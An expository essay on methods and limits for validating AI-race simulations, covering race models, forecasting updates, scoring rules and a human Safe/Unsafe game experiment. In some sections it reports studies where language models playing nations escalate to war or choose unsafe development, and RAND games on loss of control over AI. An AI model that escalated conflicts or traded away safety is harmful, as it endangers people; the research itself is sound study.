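# Validating simulations of AI races against real-world evidence: methods and limits

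## What AI-race simulations are and what it means to validate one

An AI-race simulation is a model, exercise or game that plays out competition between developers or states over advanced artificial intelligence. Researchers build such simulations because the competition that worries them is not over, so its outcome can't yet be observed. Governments and companies still have to decide how much safety work to demand and how fast to go, and some of their arguments come from simulations, such as that rivals will cut corners, that a crisis between them will escalate, or that a pause of a few weeks would or would not gain time. Validating a simulation means checking how well it represents its target system, the part of the real world it stands for. How much its conclusions should be believed depends on how well it does this.

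### Four kinds of simulation

Game-theoretic models reduce a race to players, moves and payoffs, then solve for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models a race between two players, the United States and China. In the simplest version of the model, the equilibrium is mutual sabotage, although mutual cooperation would bring the highest economic growth.

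Evolutionary models replace the calculating player with a population that copies whichever strategies have earned more. In *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), a developer that skips safety precautions moves *s* times as fast as a careful one but loses its gains to a disaster with probability *p*. Suppose the prize is close and far larger than all other income, and let half the prize, won at the careful speed, be worth 1. Two safe developers then earn 1 each, and two unsafe ones earn *s*(1 − *p*) each. An unsafe developer that meets a safe one takes the whole prize, worth 2*s*(1 − *p*), and the safe one gets nothing. Developers do better if all are safe than if all are unsafe when *s*(1 − *p*) < 1, or *p* > 1 − 1/*s*. Imitation favours safety only under a stricter condition, because safe play must earn more in total against both kinds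 of opponent. Its total of 1 + 0 must exceed the unsafe total of 3*s*(1 − *p*), so *p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

With a speed advantage of 1.5, the two disaster-risk thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. Between them, the population drifts into unsafe development even though this leaves all its members worse off. At a disaster risk of 0.75, developers who always skip precautions make up 81% of the population in the long run; at 0.9 they almost disappear. These outputs are long-run frequencies of strategies, with no dates attached. Anyone can check the algebra, but comparing the model with the world requires testing its premises, especially whether skipping precautions speeds up development, and by how much.

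In a tabletop exercise, players act as leaders, and facilitators decide the results of their choices. One example is Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about states and companies competing over AI. *Infinite Potential*, from the American policy research institute RAND, is a series of shorter games about crises that follow from artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI with abilities as broad as a person's. One set of 26 games ran between April 2025 and May 2026, typically with 10 to 16 players for two hours. The output was a recurring storyline in which players in nearly every game warned that AI could displace workers faster than unemployment systems and retraining could respond. They found no easy way to choose between keeping pace with China and protecting stability at home.

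RAND gives its players a prepared crisis, and this set consisted of economic and business scenarios, so 26 warnings about jobs are not 26 independent pieces of evidence that jobs will be lost. A useful check is to change the scenario, the facilitators and the players, and see which results recur.

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, can also act as the players. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) had them choose between safe and unsafe development in an idealised race. Others have used them to simulate war. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a single language model plays all six nations in a conflict for 14 turns. The researchers ran each of three models 30 times, since a model given the same instructions twice may act differently. These runs show how often a model acts in a certain way, but 30 runs give only a rough estimate. If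 a model went to war in three of 30 runs, its underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 27%.

More runs would narrow that range, but they wouldn't show that governments behave the same way or what caused the escalation, the steps by which one side raised the level of conflict. League and Dawson (2026) raise the question of cause in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, after a wargame in which AI players led two nuclear-armed nations. The question applies equally to Kenneth Payne's nuclear crisis games between language models. To investigate it, researchers can reword the instructions, change the rules, and have people play the same game.

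Quantitative scenario models predict when AI milestones will arrive. The best-known is the AI Futures Model, maintained by a small forecasting group called the AI Futures Project. It bases its dates on computing power, research staff and the help that AI gives to AI research. One milestone is the "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather keep its automated researchers than a team of the best human researchers working without AI. In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that this milestone would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. People arguing about AI races use such models for their timelines. A date is the easiest output to score but the least convenient, because it can't be scored definitively until the event happens. Until then, researchers have to check other quantities that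 the model implies, such as the current pace of progress.

### Verification, validation, calibration and out-of-sample tests

The example of a falling object can separate four terms that people often confuse. *Generalizing Concepts and Methods of Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (Davis, 1992), a RAND study of military simulations, uses it to distinguish a bare model from its data. The bare model is the equation height = starting height − ½*gt*², where *t* is time and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. The data are a starting height of 10,000 feet and a *g* of 32 feet per second squared.

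Verification is checking that a simulation correctly carries out its own rules. For example, a program might compute the height in feet of an object dropped from 10,000 feet as 10,000 − 16*t*², where *t* is the time in seconds. After ten seconds it should return 8,400 feet. If the programmer typed *t* in place of *t*², it returns 9,840 and fails verification, whether or not the formula describes gravity accurately.

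Validation is checking that the simulation represents its target well enough for a stated purpose. For the free-fall equation, this means dropping something and comparing its fall with the prediction. The equation works well for a cannonball over a few seconds but badly for a skydiver, because it leaves out air resistance, which limits a falling person to about 120 miles an hour.

Calibration means adjusting a model's numbers so that its output fits known data. Our skydiver falls about 355 feet in the first five seconds, while the equation gives 400. Lowering *g* to 28.4 makes the two agree. An out-of-sample test then compares the calibrated model with data not used in the adjustment. At 20 seconds, the calibrated equation gives 5,680 feet, but the real distance is closer to 2,850. The equation still leaves out air resistance, which the adjustment hid only for the first five seconds.

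The AI Futures Model went through much the same sequence in 2026. In August the AI Futures Project anchored it separately to the speed-up AI gives programmers, the revenue of the leading AI company, and the length of the coding tasks AI can complete. All three approaches gave similar dates for the full automation of coding, and the forecasters found the agreement somewhat encouraging.

Then METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice the historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI itself. Lifland and colleagues calculated that this implied a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI. Even the most aggressive of their August forecasts had put the chance of so large a speed-up by November below 4%. The forecasts failed this out-of-sample test, and Lifland and colleagues reported the result as surprising given their model.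 Agreement among the three anchors had given little protection against error because they shared one model and relied on the same people's guesses for its inputs.

The forecasters then kept only the simulated futures that matched the new estimate, which gave a median date of February 2027 for the superhuman researcher. This is a reasonable way to forecast, but the November figure is now part of the calibration, so only later observations can test the filtered model.

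Some of the mismatch may come from the real-world measurement, since METR would not have been surprised by a true overall rate anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. Hermann, Phillips and Thorson (1973), in *Theories and Forecasting in International Relations*, illustrated the general problem with an astronomer who calculates where an unseen planet should be and finds nothing there. Either the theory of the planet or the theory of optics behind the telescope may be wrong. Hermann et al. warned that international relations researchers are too quick to blame the simulation, when their own concepts and measures have seldom been systematically confirmed.

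Models of AI progress also have little data to test them against. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) offers an eight-parameter alternative to the AI Futures Model, which has 33 parameters, one of which can move the predicted date for automating coding from 2028 to 2049. The paper's author wanted to test the simpler model against the years before 2026 but judged this probably not feasible, because the effect it is meant to represent, AI doing AI research, was minimal before 2025.

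### Assumptions, process and outcome

Validating a simulation can mean comparing its assumptions, the process by which one step leads to the next, or its outcome with the world. A simulation can match the world on one of these and not on the others. Davis similarly divides the validity of military models into structural, descriptive and predictive validity, and gives an example of every combination. A statistical rule that forecasts next week's weather from today's weather and the month may predict well without representing how weather works. A good model of a whole military campaign may contain the right units and explain the result convincingly afterwards, yet have been useless for predicting it because nobody knew beforehand how well the enemy would fight.

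Han and colleagues assume, among other things, that the risk of disaster rises in proportion to how often a developer skips precautions, and that disaster can happen only once the race is over. They concede that smaller disasters might come earlier. Evidence about either assumption would bear on the model even if no AI race ever finished.

Simulations with language-model players are most vulnerable to error in process, the way players arrive at their choices. Pham and colleagues found that models with similar overall rates of unsafe play could respond quite differently to a rival's last move and to being ahead or behind. They also found that a model could reproduce the rules of the game well and still make mistakes about its current state. A researcher who compared only overall rates with human rates might therefore report a match even though the models and the people behaved differently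 and for different reasons.

Most people who ask whether a simulation "got it right" are asking about its outcomes. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared a published scenario of an AI race with real outcomes. They estimated that progress on its quantitative measures was roughly 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised the figure to about 75%. But a simulation can match an outcome by luck, or because several causes pushed the same way and the model happened to include one of them. Hermann and colleagues recommend repeated forecasts to expose such cases, which is easier for trade negotiations than for a race that may happen only once.

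### Validity for a purpose

How close a simulation's fit has to be depends on its purpose. Hermann and colleagues (1973), who count simulations as one type of theory, define a theory T as valid with respect to a purpose P "to the extent T achieves P". They list six purposes: discovering alternatives, evaluating alternative outcomes, prediction, instruction, constructing hypotheses and theory, and exploring universes that do not exist. On this view, it makes little sense to ask whether a simulation is valid without specifying a purpose.

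Higher stakes require greater accuracy. A scholar studying how much rival alliances interact at different levels of conflict may accept a modest fit. A government needs a far better fit if it is deciding whether to sign an arms treaty based on a theory about how many missile launchers the other side could build undetected.

RAND's games show how a simulation can be valid for teaching but not for prediction. A second report in RAND's *Infinite Potential* series covers 26 games about loss of control over AI. Its purpose is to help officials prepare by identifying which decisions would matter and which plans and capabilities they would want to have ready. A former official might learn from a game that no agency has the authority to act in the first week of such a crisis, and that lesson holds even if the crisis never occurs. But the same two-hour game has almost no value as a prediction, because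 the designers chose the crisis, the players risked nothing, and the number of games that ended in a given way is weak evidence of how probable that ending is.

In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulate AI companies, their evaluators, regulators and funders, and describe their model as a way to generate hypotheses rather than predictions. Such a model can reasonably be held to a lower standard of validation than a predictive one, as long as readers do not later quote its hypotheses as findings.

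Simulations are also used to compare policies. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used his group's modelling to estimate how much later dangerous capabilities would arrive if Anthropic delayed the main training run of its next model by six weeks while other research continued. The median estimate was two or three days, which he thought slightly too low. A model's track record on dates does not settle whether to trust such estimates, because a model can predict the date correctly and still misjudge the effect of a delay. It can also be a year out on the date but right about the effect, if the error shifts the date equally with and without the delay.

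### A test case: falling behind and taking risks

The claim that competitors who fall behind take more risks with safety appears in much of the writing on AI races and makes a good test case. Han and colleagues treat it as a premise, writing that countries or companies may cut corners "to avoid falling behind". It is also common in public debate. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), an OpenAI researcher warned that fear of falling behind could drive governments to tolerate catastrophic risks. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a commercially driven race to the bottom can make the dangers of AI more acute.

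These statements differ slightly from the test claim, which is that, other things equal, a competitor that is behind takes more risk than it would if it were level or ahead. A leader with a narrow margin can also fear falling behind, and a race to the bottom may lower everyone's standards at the same rate, including the front-runners'. Testimony from inside the industry shows that well-placed people believe the pressure exists, but not which competitors give in to it.

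The evolutionary model cannot settle the matter either, because none of its strategies responds to a developer's position in the race. Some developers are always safe, some are always unsafe, and conditional developers start safe and then copy their rival's previous move. A conditional developer facing an always-unsafe one is behind after the first round and turns unsafe in the second. An observer would see a laggard taking risks, but the developer would only be copying its rival.

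Any real case can contain the same confusion, so useful evidence has to record who was behind, what risk each side took, what the rival had just done, and how the leader behaved. Experiments with people come closest to controlling all of these, but their stakes are small. Pham and colleagues summarise one such study, in which exploratory analyses linked unsafe choices to being ahead or behind, the opponent's previous action, and the player's own first move. Crises and arms races between states have real stakes but poor controls. Past technology competitions add commercial rivalry. The AI industry's own record is closest to the races being simulated, though companies disclose their safety work selectively and the order of the leaders keeps changing.

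## Turning simulated outcomes into things that can be observed and scored

To check whether developers who are behind take more risks, a researcher has to decide how to measure "behind" and "risk" from existing records. This is difficult because the variables in race models are chosen to simplify the algebra and rarely match anything a company reports. One early model is small enough to work through completely.

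### A race to build the first AI

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *µ*, then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers never finish an AI, so their precautions don't affect the outcome.

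A team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds, 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* is the team's enmity towards the rival. At an enmity of 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability, *µ*, determines how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score, which seldom changes the winner if capabilities range up to 10 but usually can if they range only up to 0.1.

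Armstrong and colleagues solve for the equilibrium under three assumptions about what the teams know. In one, no team knows any capability, including its own, so all teams choose the same *s* and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/*µ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *se*, so the team's expected gain is ε*se*/*µ*. It also becomes ε more likely to cause a disaster in the cases it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/*n*. The gain and loss are equal at *s* = *µ*/(*en*). If that figure exceeds 1, the teams choose complete safety.

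If each team knows only its own capability *x*, the equilibrium is *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), with the same cap. Weak teams take fewer precautions than strong ones. The strongest team still wins, so a disaster is likely only when even that team is weak.

If all capabilities are public, the leader's choice of safety level depends on the gap Δ between the top two teams. When the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can win only by going below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth slightly less than *s* − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The runner-up has no reason to undercut the leader when *s* is at most Δ/*e*, so the leader chooses that level, again capped at 1. The leader therefore takes large risks when its rival is close.

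With *µ* set at 2, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No information | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Extra teams raise the danger in every row here, but they lower it when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. This is because a larger group is less likely to be all weak. At an enmity of 0.5 and a *µ* of 6, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 2.1% to 0.5%.

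Complete ignorance is never more dangerous than knowledge in this model, though public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when both *µ* and enmity are low. This result depends partly on the rule that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) gives the weaker of two states some chance of winning by luck. That chance shrinks as the race's decisiveness, *m*, rises. A lead of 0.5 wins 62% of the time when *m* is 1 and 99% of the time when it is 10. In their model, public information is more dangerous than private information only in highly decisive races. States that discover they are far apart compete less, while states that discover they are close cut corners. In less decisive races, the first effect outweighs the second. Using these models to argue for or against secrecy therefore also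 requires an estimate of decisiveness.

The models also complicate the test claim about falling behind. In the private-information race, weak teams take more risks without knowing whether they are behind, while in the public-information race only the leader's risk matters. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that a laggard holds back from risky technology if enmity is moderate or if it is too far behind to have much chance of winning, but cuts corners on safety when enmity is high and the leader is within reach. A record of only who was ahead would mix these situations together, so a useful dataset also has to include the distance between competitors and some measure of their hostility.

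### Proxies and how they mislead

Nobody can observe *c*, *s*, *e* or *µ* directly, so each needs a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it.

For **capability**, the natural measure is a developer's lead on benchmarks, the standard tests that companies use to compare models. A company can inflate its lead by training for the test, or hide it by keeping its best model private. Even better tests would still measure the finished product, which reflects *c* − *s*, whereas capability in the model is what a team has before it puts resources into safety. A mediocre team that skipped precautions can therefore score the same as a strong team that took them. If skipping precautions moves developers up the rankings, the data may suggest that laggards are careful, even if the leaders were reckless because they feared falling behind. Researchers should therefore measure position before the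 safety decision. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention GDP and military spending as sources of a state's capability. Both precede the decision, but they are a crude guide to who is good at AI.

Testing time, such as the number of days between the end of training and release, could stand in for safety. But a company might shorten testing because it is in a hurry or because it has automated its tests. It might also lengthen testing because the new model is more dangerous, and the release could still carry more risk than the last one. The number of safety staff is another possible measure, but it doesn't show whether those people can stop a release, and a company can raise it by renaming another team. Neither measure converts into *s*, which is a probability. For example, cutting testing from eight weeks to four might double the chance of a disaster or barely change it.

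The **gap** between the leader and the runner-up could be measured as the number of months between their releases of comparable models. But companies choose release dates partly in response to each other. A runner-up can shorten the measured gap by rushing out an unfinished model, so here too the proxy partly reflects the behaviour it should help to explain.

A researcher could estimate ***µ*** by dividing the spread in the teams' progress by the time that full precautions take. If differences in skill alone would put the teams up to six months apart, and full precautions take two months, *µ* is about 3. The teams still in the race are probably more alike than all those that entered, so this estimate is likely to be too low and to make the race look too dangerous.

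**Enmity** is harder to measure. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing it through shared discoveries, joint projects and agreed aims, which a researcher could count. But two companies may publish safety research together while each believes that losing the race would ruin it. Hostile speeches are also a poor guide if they are meant to win over legislators.

Even the **number of teams** involves judgement. A researcher could count two countries, five leading companies, or every company within a year of the leader. In the table above, at an enmity of 1 and with no information, counting five teams instead of two raises the risk of disaster from 0% to 60%.

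### Many runs and one history

A simulation can be run many times, but there is only one real history to compare the runs with. *Empirical Validation of Agent-Based Models* (Windrum, Fagiolo and Moneta, 2007) describes the real-world data as a list of variables for each agent over a finite set of periods. If nobody observed the individual agents, only totals are available. For an AI race, the data cover a few developers over a few years.

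The simulated data are incomplete as well. *A theoretical framework for conducting multi-level studies of complex social systems* (2013) points out that a finite set of runs samples only part of what a model can generate, which is a particular problem for rare or one-off events. An outcome with a 1% chance of occurring in each run has about a 74% chance of never appearing in 30 runs.

Meteorologists use a standard method called a rank histogram to compare a spread of runs with reality. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research describes it in its guide to checking weather forecasts. The forecaster sorts the runs from lowest to highest, notes where the real value falls among them, and repeats this on many occasions. If the spread is right, the real value lands in every position equally often. If it lands too often at the extremes, the runs are too alike, and if it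 lands too often in the middle, they vary too much.

When 30 runs are ranked, the real value can fall in any of 31 positions among them. Even if the simulation has the right spread, the real value will fall below or above all the runs about 6% of the time. One race gives only one such position. A real value outside all 30 runs is some evidence against the simulation, but a value inside them is only weak support, because a simulation that allows almost any outcome would also include it.

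Matching an average is easier still, and a simulation could do it exactly while being badly wrong about the danger. Suppose two equally capable teams in the Armstrong model both choose a safety level of 0.8, which gives a 20% chance of disaster. If one chooses 1 and the other 0.6, the average is unchanged, but the less cautious team wins and the chance of disaster doubles to 40%.

This matters especially for simulations with language-model players. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 such social simulations, 14 of which had some real-world data for comparison. All 14 checked the average, but only nine checked the variation, and most of those nine found less variation than among people. In a game where players try to guess two-thirds of the average guess, GPT-4 reproduced the most common human answers, such as 33 and 50, but gave less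 common ones far too rarely.

A simulation can match the real distribution of outcomes and still get the order of events wrong. *SocioVerse2* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used language models to simulate households that move when too few of their neighbours belong to their own group. Given only statistics about their neighbourhood, all the households were satisfied by step 12. When they were also given considerations such as moving costs and patience, they reached the same segregated endpoint at step 18, so the endpoint alone can't distinguish the two versions. The test claim depends on the order of events. It fits a developer that falls behind in March and cuts its testing in June, but not one that cuts its testing in March and falls behind in June, though a yearly summary would look identical for both.

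### Scores and baselines

Once a simulation gives a probability for something observable, a researcher can score that probability. The usual measure is the Brier score, introduced in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950). In its common modern form, it is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The researcher averages this over all the forecasts, and a lower average is better.

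Suppose a simulation gives a probability of 0.8 that a trailing developer will shorten its testing this year, and the developer does. The score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. A baseline, a simple rival prediction that the simulation has to beat, might say 0.5 and score 0.25. The skill score is 1 minus the ratio of the two:

1 − 0.04/0.25 = 0.84

A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, a forecast no better than the baseline has 0, and a worse one is negative. (Brier's original formula also counts the error on the event not happening. That doubles both scores and leaves the skill unchanged.)

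One result like this means very little. Had the developer kept its testing as it was, the same forecast would have scored 0.64, for a skill of −1.56. Even if 0.8 is exactly right, the score averages 0.16 over many such events, for a skill of 0.36. The score does give forecasters a reason to report what they believe, which was one of Brier's aims. A forecaster who believes 0.8 but announces certainty worsens the expected score from 0.16 to 0.20.

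The choice of baseline can matter as much as the forecast. If an event happens in 2% of years, someone who knows only that figure and forecasts it every year will score about 0.02 on average, which is a skill of 0.92 relative to always forecasting 50%. The Joint Working Group warns that chance is usually not the best comparison and suggests using the long-term average or persistence, the assumption that nothing will change. Brier's paper contains an example with ten forecasts of rain. On his scale the forecaster scored 0.19, while always forecasting 50% would have scored 0.50 and always forecasting the true frequency of 30% would have scored 0.42. The forecaster's skill is 0.62 against the 50% baseline and 0.55 against the true frequency.

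For AI races, persistence is often the better baseline, predicting that the leader stays in front and that the next model gets as much testing as the last. Where there is a clear trend, the baseline should extend it, since a simulation should get no credit for predicting that AI will keep improving. A catastrophe caused by a race has no past frequency to use as a baseline, and scoring forecasts on its absence so far would mostly reward low probabilities.

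Researchers also need to fix their predictions, and their rules for turning records into data, before they see the results. Suppose they have three ways to define "behind", four measures of safety and two time windows, which makes 24 possible tests. If each test had a 5% chance of supporting the claim by accident, and the tests were independent, at least one would do so 71% of the time. Real measures overlap, so the figure would be lower, but researchers could still be tempted to pick the test that supports the claim. A usable prediction would specify the developers, the measure, the size of the change, the deadline and the probability. It would also specify how to treat a company that discloses nothing, because counting silence as safety or as recklessness could decide the result. The people who code the safety decisions should preferably not know which developers were behind.

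Predicting events before they happen matters more when a simulation uses language models. Wu and colleagues warn that a past event may appear in a model's training data, and that the model may identify it even after researchers remove the names. A successful "prediction" of that event may then be recall.

### A simulation with a census to check against

The Chicago study in SocioVerse2 shows how much more a researcher can do with good data. Zhang and colleagues represented the city's 2.65 million residents by 19,235 weighted agents in 781 census tracts. A language model decided whether each type of household was content and, if not, where it should move. The main measure was the dissimilarity index, which is 0 when two groups are spread evenly across the city and 1 when they share no tract.

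The researchers started from the 2010 census and moved 15% of households at random. That lowered the index for Black and White residents from 0.835 to 0.716. They then ran the simulation for 15 steps, with five different random displacements, to see whether the census pattern would return.

| Dissimilarity index | After displacement | After 15 steps | 2010 census |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black–White | 0.716 | 0.782 | 0.835 |
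| Hispanic–White | 0.500 | 0.577 | 0.608 |
| Asian–White | 0.423 | 0.435 | 0.434 |

The simulation closed a little over half of the Black–White gap and about 70% of the Hispanic–White gap. It closed only 30% of the gap in Black isolation, which measures how much Black residents live among other Black residents. The simulated racial make-up of individual tracts accounted for 79% of the variation in their real make-up, but part of that match was there from the start, because 85% of households began where the census put them.

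Zhang and colleagues also ran five rule-based baselines. Random reassignment nearly eliminated segregation, with a Black–White index of about 0.05. A rule that weighed each tract's attractions ended at 0.839, much closer to the census than the language model did, but it made Asian and White residents too segregated. Households under the rules kept moving as fast as the limits allowed, whereas the language model's households gradually settled down. The language model scores best if the test is all three indices together, but not if it is the Black–White index alone, which is a good reason to choose the test beforehand.

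To find out what produced the recovery, the researchers removed parts of the simulation one at a time on a subset of 218 tracts. The Black–White index rose by 0.110 in the intact version but fell by 0.033 when they took race out of the instructions. Without the limits on movement, segregation rose above the census level. When they shuffled the tracts' other attributes, such as safety and schools, about 60% of the recovery remained. The result therefore depended on racial preferences, as the theory behind the simulation requires. It also depended on limits that the researchers had added to prevent runaway sorting, so ending near the census level is weaker evidence for the simulation.

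Even this test is limited. No real event displaced a random 15% of Chicago's households, so the study shows that the simulation tends to return to a known pattern, but doesn't show that it can predict how the city will change. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that "what if" experiments remain hard to validate because the alternative never happened. They also report only the final version of each study.

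A simulation of an AI race could copy much of the design. Repeated runs, rule-based rivals and ablations (removing one component at a time) mainly require computing time. But developers' safety levels have no equivalent of the census, which gave a nearly complete record of where people lived, covering hundreds of places, with an agreed index for the outcome. There are also too few developers for errors to average out, and there is no finished race to compare the simulation with. The Chicago team could also base its households' preferences on nine published studies of how people choose where to live. For choices between speed and safety under competition, the nearest equivalent is a handful of experiments in which people play the race themselves.

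## Comparing simulated players with people in the same race game

The most direct way to check simulated players is to have people play the same game. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) did this with pairs of paid participants in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* and compared their choices with an evolutionary model of the race. Pham and colleagues then had language models play it under the same rules.

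### The Safe/Unsafe game

Two players each run a company in a technology race. In every round they choose at the same time between Safe development, which moves a company forward by 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moves it forward by 1.5. They also earn an income each round, in experimental currency units:

| Own move | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
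| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

These figures come from dividing 4 units between the companies in proportion to their speed, then subtracting 1 unit from a Safe company's share for its precautions. An Unsafe company facing a Safe one gets 4 × 1.5/2.5 = 2.4, and the Safe one gets 4 × 1/2.5 − 1 = 0.6. An Unsafe company earns more in that round than a Safe one would, whatever its rival does.

The race lasts at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one. It averages nine rounds, and the players don't know which will be the last. The player who has gone further wins a prize of 100 units, and players who tie share it.

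Only a player who wins or ties can then suffer a setback, losing everything they earned in the race. The probability of a setback is the share of that player's moves that were Unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Here is a five-round race between players A and B with a cap of 60%:

| Round | A's move | B's move | A's progress | B's progress | A's income | B's income |
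|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unsafe | Safe | 1.5 | 1 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| 2 | Safe | Unsafe | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| 3 | Safe | Safe | 3.5 | 3.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | Unsafe | Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | Safe | Unsafe | 6 | 6.5 | 0.6 | 2.4 |

B wins and has 108.4 units, made up of 8.4 in income plus the prize. Three of its five moves were Unsafe, so its chance of a setback is 60% × 3/5 = 36% and its expected payoff is 69.4 units. A keeps 6.6. If B had played Safe in the last round, the two would have tied and B's expected payoff would have been only 43.3. Playing Unsafe in that round would still have been better for B if the maximum chance of a setback were 90% instead of 60%, with an expected payoff of 49.9 compared with 36.5 for Safe.

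Two consequences of the rules matter for the test claim about falling behind. An Unsafe move takes a player half a step further than a Safe move, so the player in front has always played Unsafe more often. And because losers face no setback, a trailing player's Unsafe moves are dangerous only if that player catches up. With a cap of 90%, a player can even do better by staying behind. Against a rival who always plays Unsafe, a player who does the same can expect 6.8 units. A player who plays Safe once and Unsafe from then on can expect 16.6, because they stay half a step behind and never risk a setback.

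Over a whole race, two players who always choose Safe can expect 59 units each. Two who always choose Unsafe can expect 61.2 with a cap of 10%, 27.2 with 60% and 6.8 with 90%. Only the 60% and 90% caps therefore create a conflict between what is tempting in each round and what is best for both players.

### What people did

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid studies, and 340 finished. Most of the others ran out of time, and 27 failed a comprehension test five times. Participants received £2 plus a bonus of up to £5, and the race prize was worth £2.

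The researchers preregistered the prediction that people would play Safe more often with a cap of 90% than with 60%. The two caps lie on either side of 78%, the threshold above which imitation favours safety at this speed advantage. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) also gives this threshold. But from the second round on, participants chose Unsafe about equally often, 55.8% of the time with the 60% cap and 56.4% with the 90% cap.

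The researchers had also predicted that people's taste for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, would be related to their Unsafe play. They found no significant relationship.

They then added a group with a cap of 10%, because a revised model predicted a clearer difference there. This group chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time, significantly more than either other group (*p* = 0.049 for each comparison). But the groups played on different dates and differed in make-up, with South Africans making up 69% of the group with the 10% cap and 23% of the group with the 60% cap. In regressions that adjusted for nationality, age, sex and taste for risk, and allowed for the pairing of players, the caps had no significant effect.

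After neither registered prediction was supported, the researchers explored how players responded to the course of the race. They fitted logistic regressions to 2,888 decisions that 338 people made in the second round or later. The coefficients are changes in the log-odds of playing Unsafe.

The clearest result is that players were more likely to choose Unsafe after their rival did, when their own last move was Safe and the two were about level. In the most detailed regression, the coefficient for the rival's Unsafe move was 0.607 (*p* = 0.002), which multiplies the odds of choosing Unsafe by 1.8. Someone who would otherwise have chosen Unsafe half the time would do so about 65% of the time.

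The estimate is smaller, at 0.282 (*p* = 0.057), in the type of regression the researchers had registered, which gives each pair its own general level of Unsafe play. Some of the apparent copying may therefore come from pairs in which both people played Unsafe a lot. However, the researchers matched players at random, so a level that two partners share could result from their earlier reactions to each other.

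### The evidence on falling behind

The evidence for the paper's title is the coefficient on a player's lead, meaning the player's progress minus the rival's. A negative coefficient means that players chose Unsafe more often the further behind they were. Its value depends on the regression:

| Effect of the lead | Adjusted for first-round choice? | Coefficient | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same in all situations | No | +0.106 | 0.06 |
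| Same in all situations | Yes | +0.065 | 0.33 |
| When both last played Safe | No | −0.238 | 0.113 |
| When both last played Safe | Yes | −0.296 | 0.048 |
| When both last played Safe, with a level for each pair | No | −0.286 | 0.064 |

Only one of the five results is significant at the usual 5% level, and only just. When the regression assumes that a lead has the same effect in all situations, the sign is the opposite of what the title implies. The negative coefficients apply only where both players have just chosen Safe. Adding up the terms of the most detailed regression gives the effect of a lead in the other situations:

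| | Rival last played Safe | Rival last played Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player last played Safe** | −0.296 | −0.078 |
| **Player last played Unsafe** | +0.170 | +0.205 |

These sums are imprecise because their terms have standard errors of roughly 0.15 to 0.2. Still, they suggest that players who had just chosen Safe became more likely to choose Unsafe when they were behind, while those who had just chosen Unsafe became more likely to choose it again when they were ahead. The first effect is also small. Being one Unsafe move (half a step) behind would raise the chance of choosing Unsafe from 50% to about 54%, whereas an Unsafe move by the rival would raise it to 65%.

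Part of this instability comes from the rules of the game. People inclined to play Unsafe end up in front, which raises the coefficient and could hide a real tendency for players who are behind to take risks. A player's first-round choice is a rough measure of that inclination, and adjusting for it lowers the coefficient in both kinds of regression. So the data don't refute the title, but they don't justify the word "drives". Fernández Domingos and Han themselves warn against reading the associations as causal.

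Copying a rival can also be mistaken for a reaction to falling behind, as it can in the evolutionary model. The two produce the same moves in the second round and can be told apart only later, for example when a player is behind but the rival has just played Safe.

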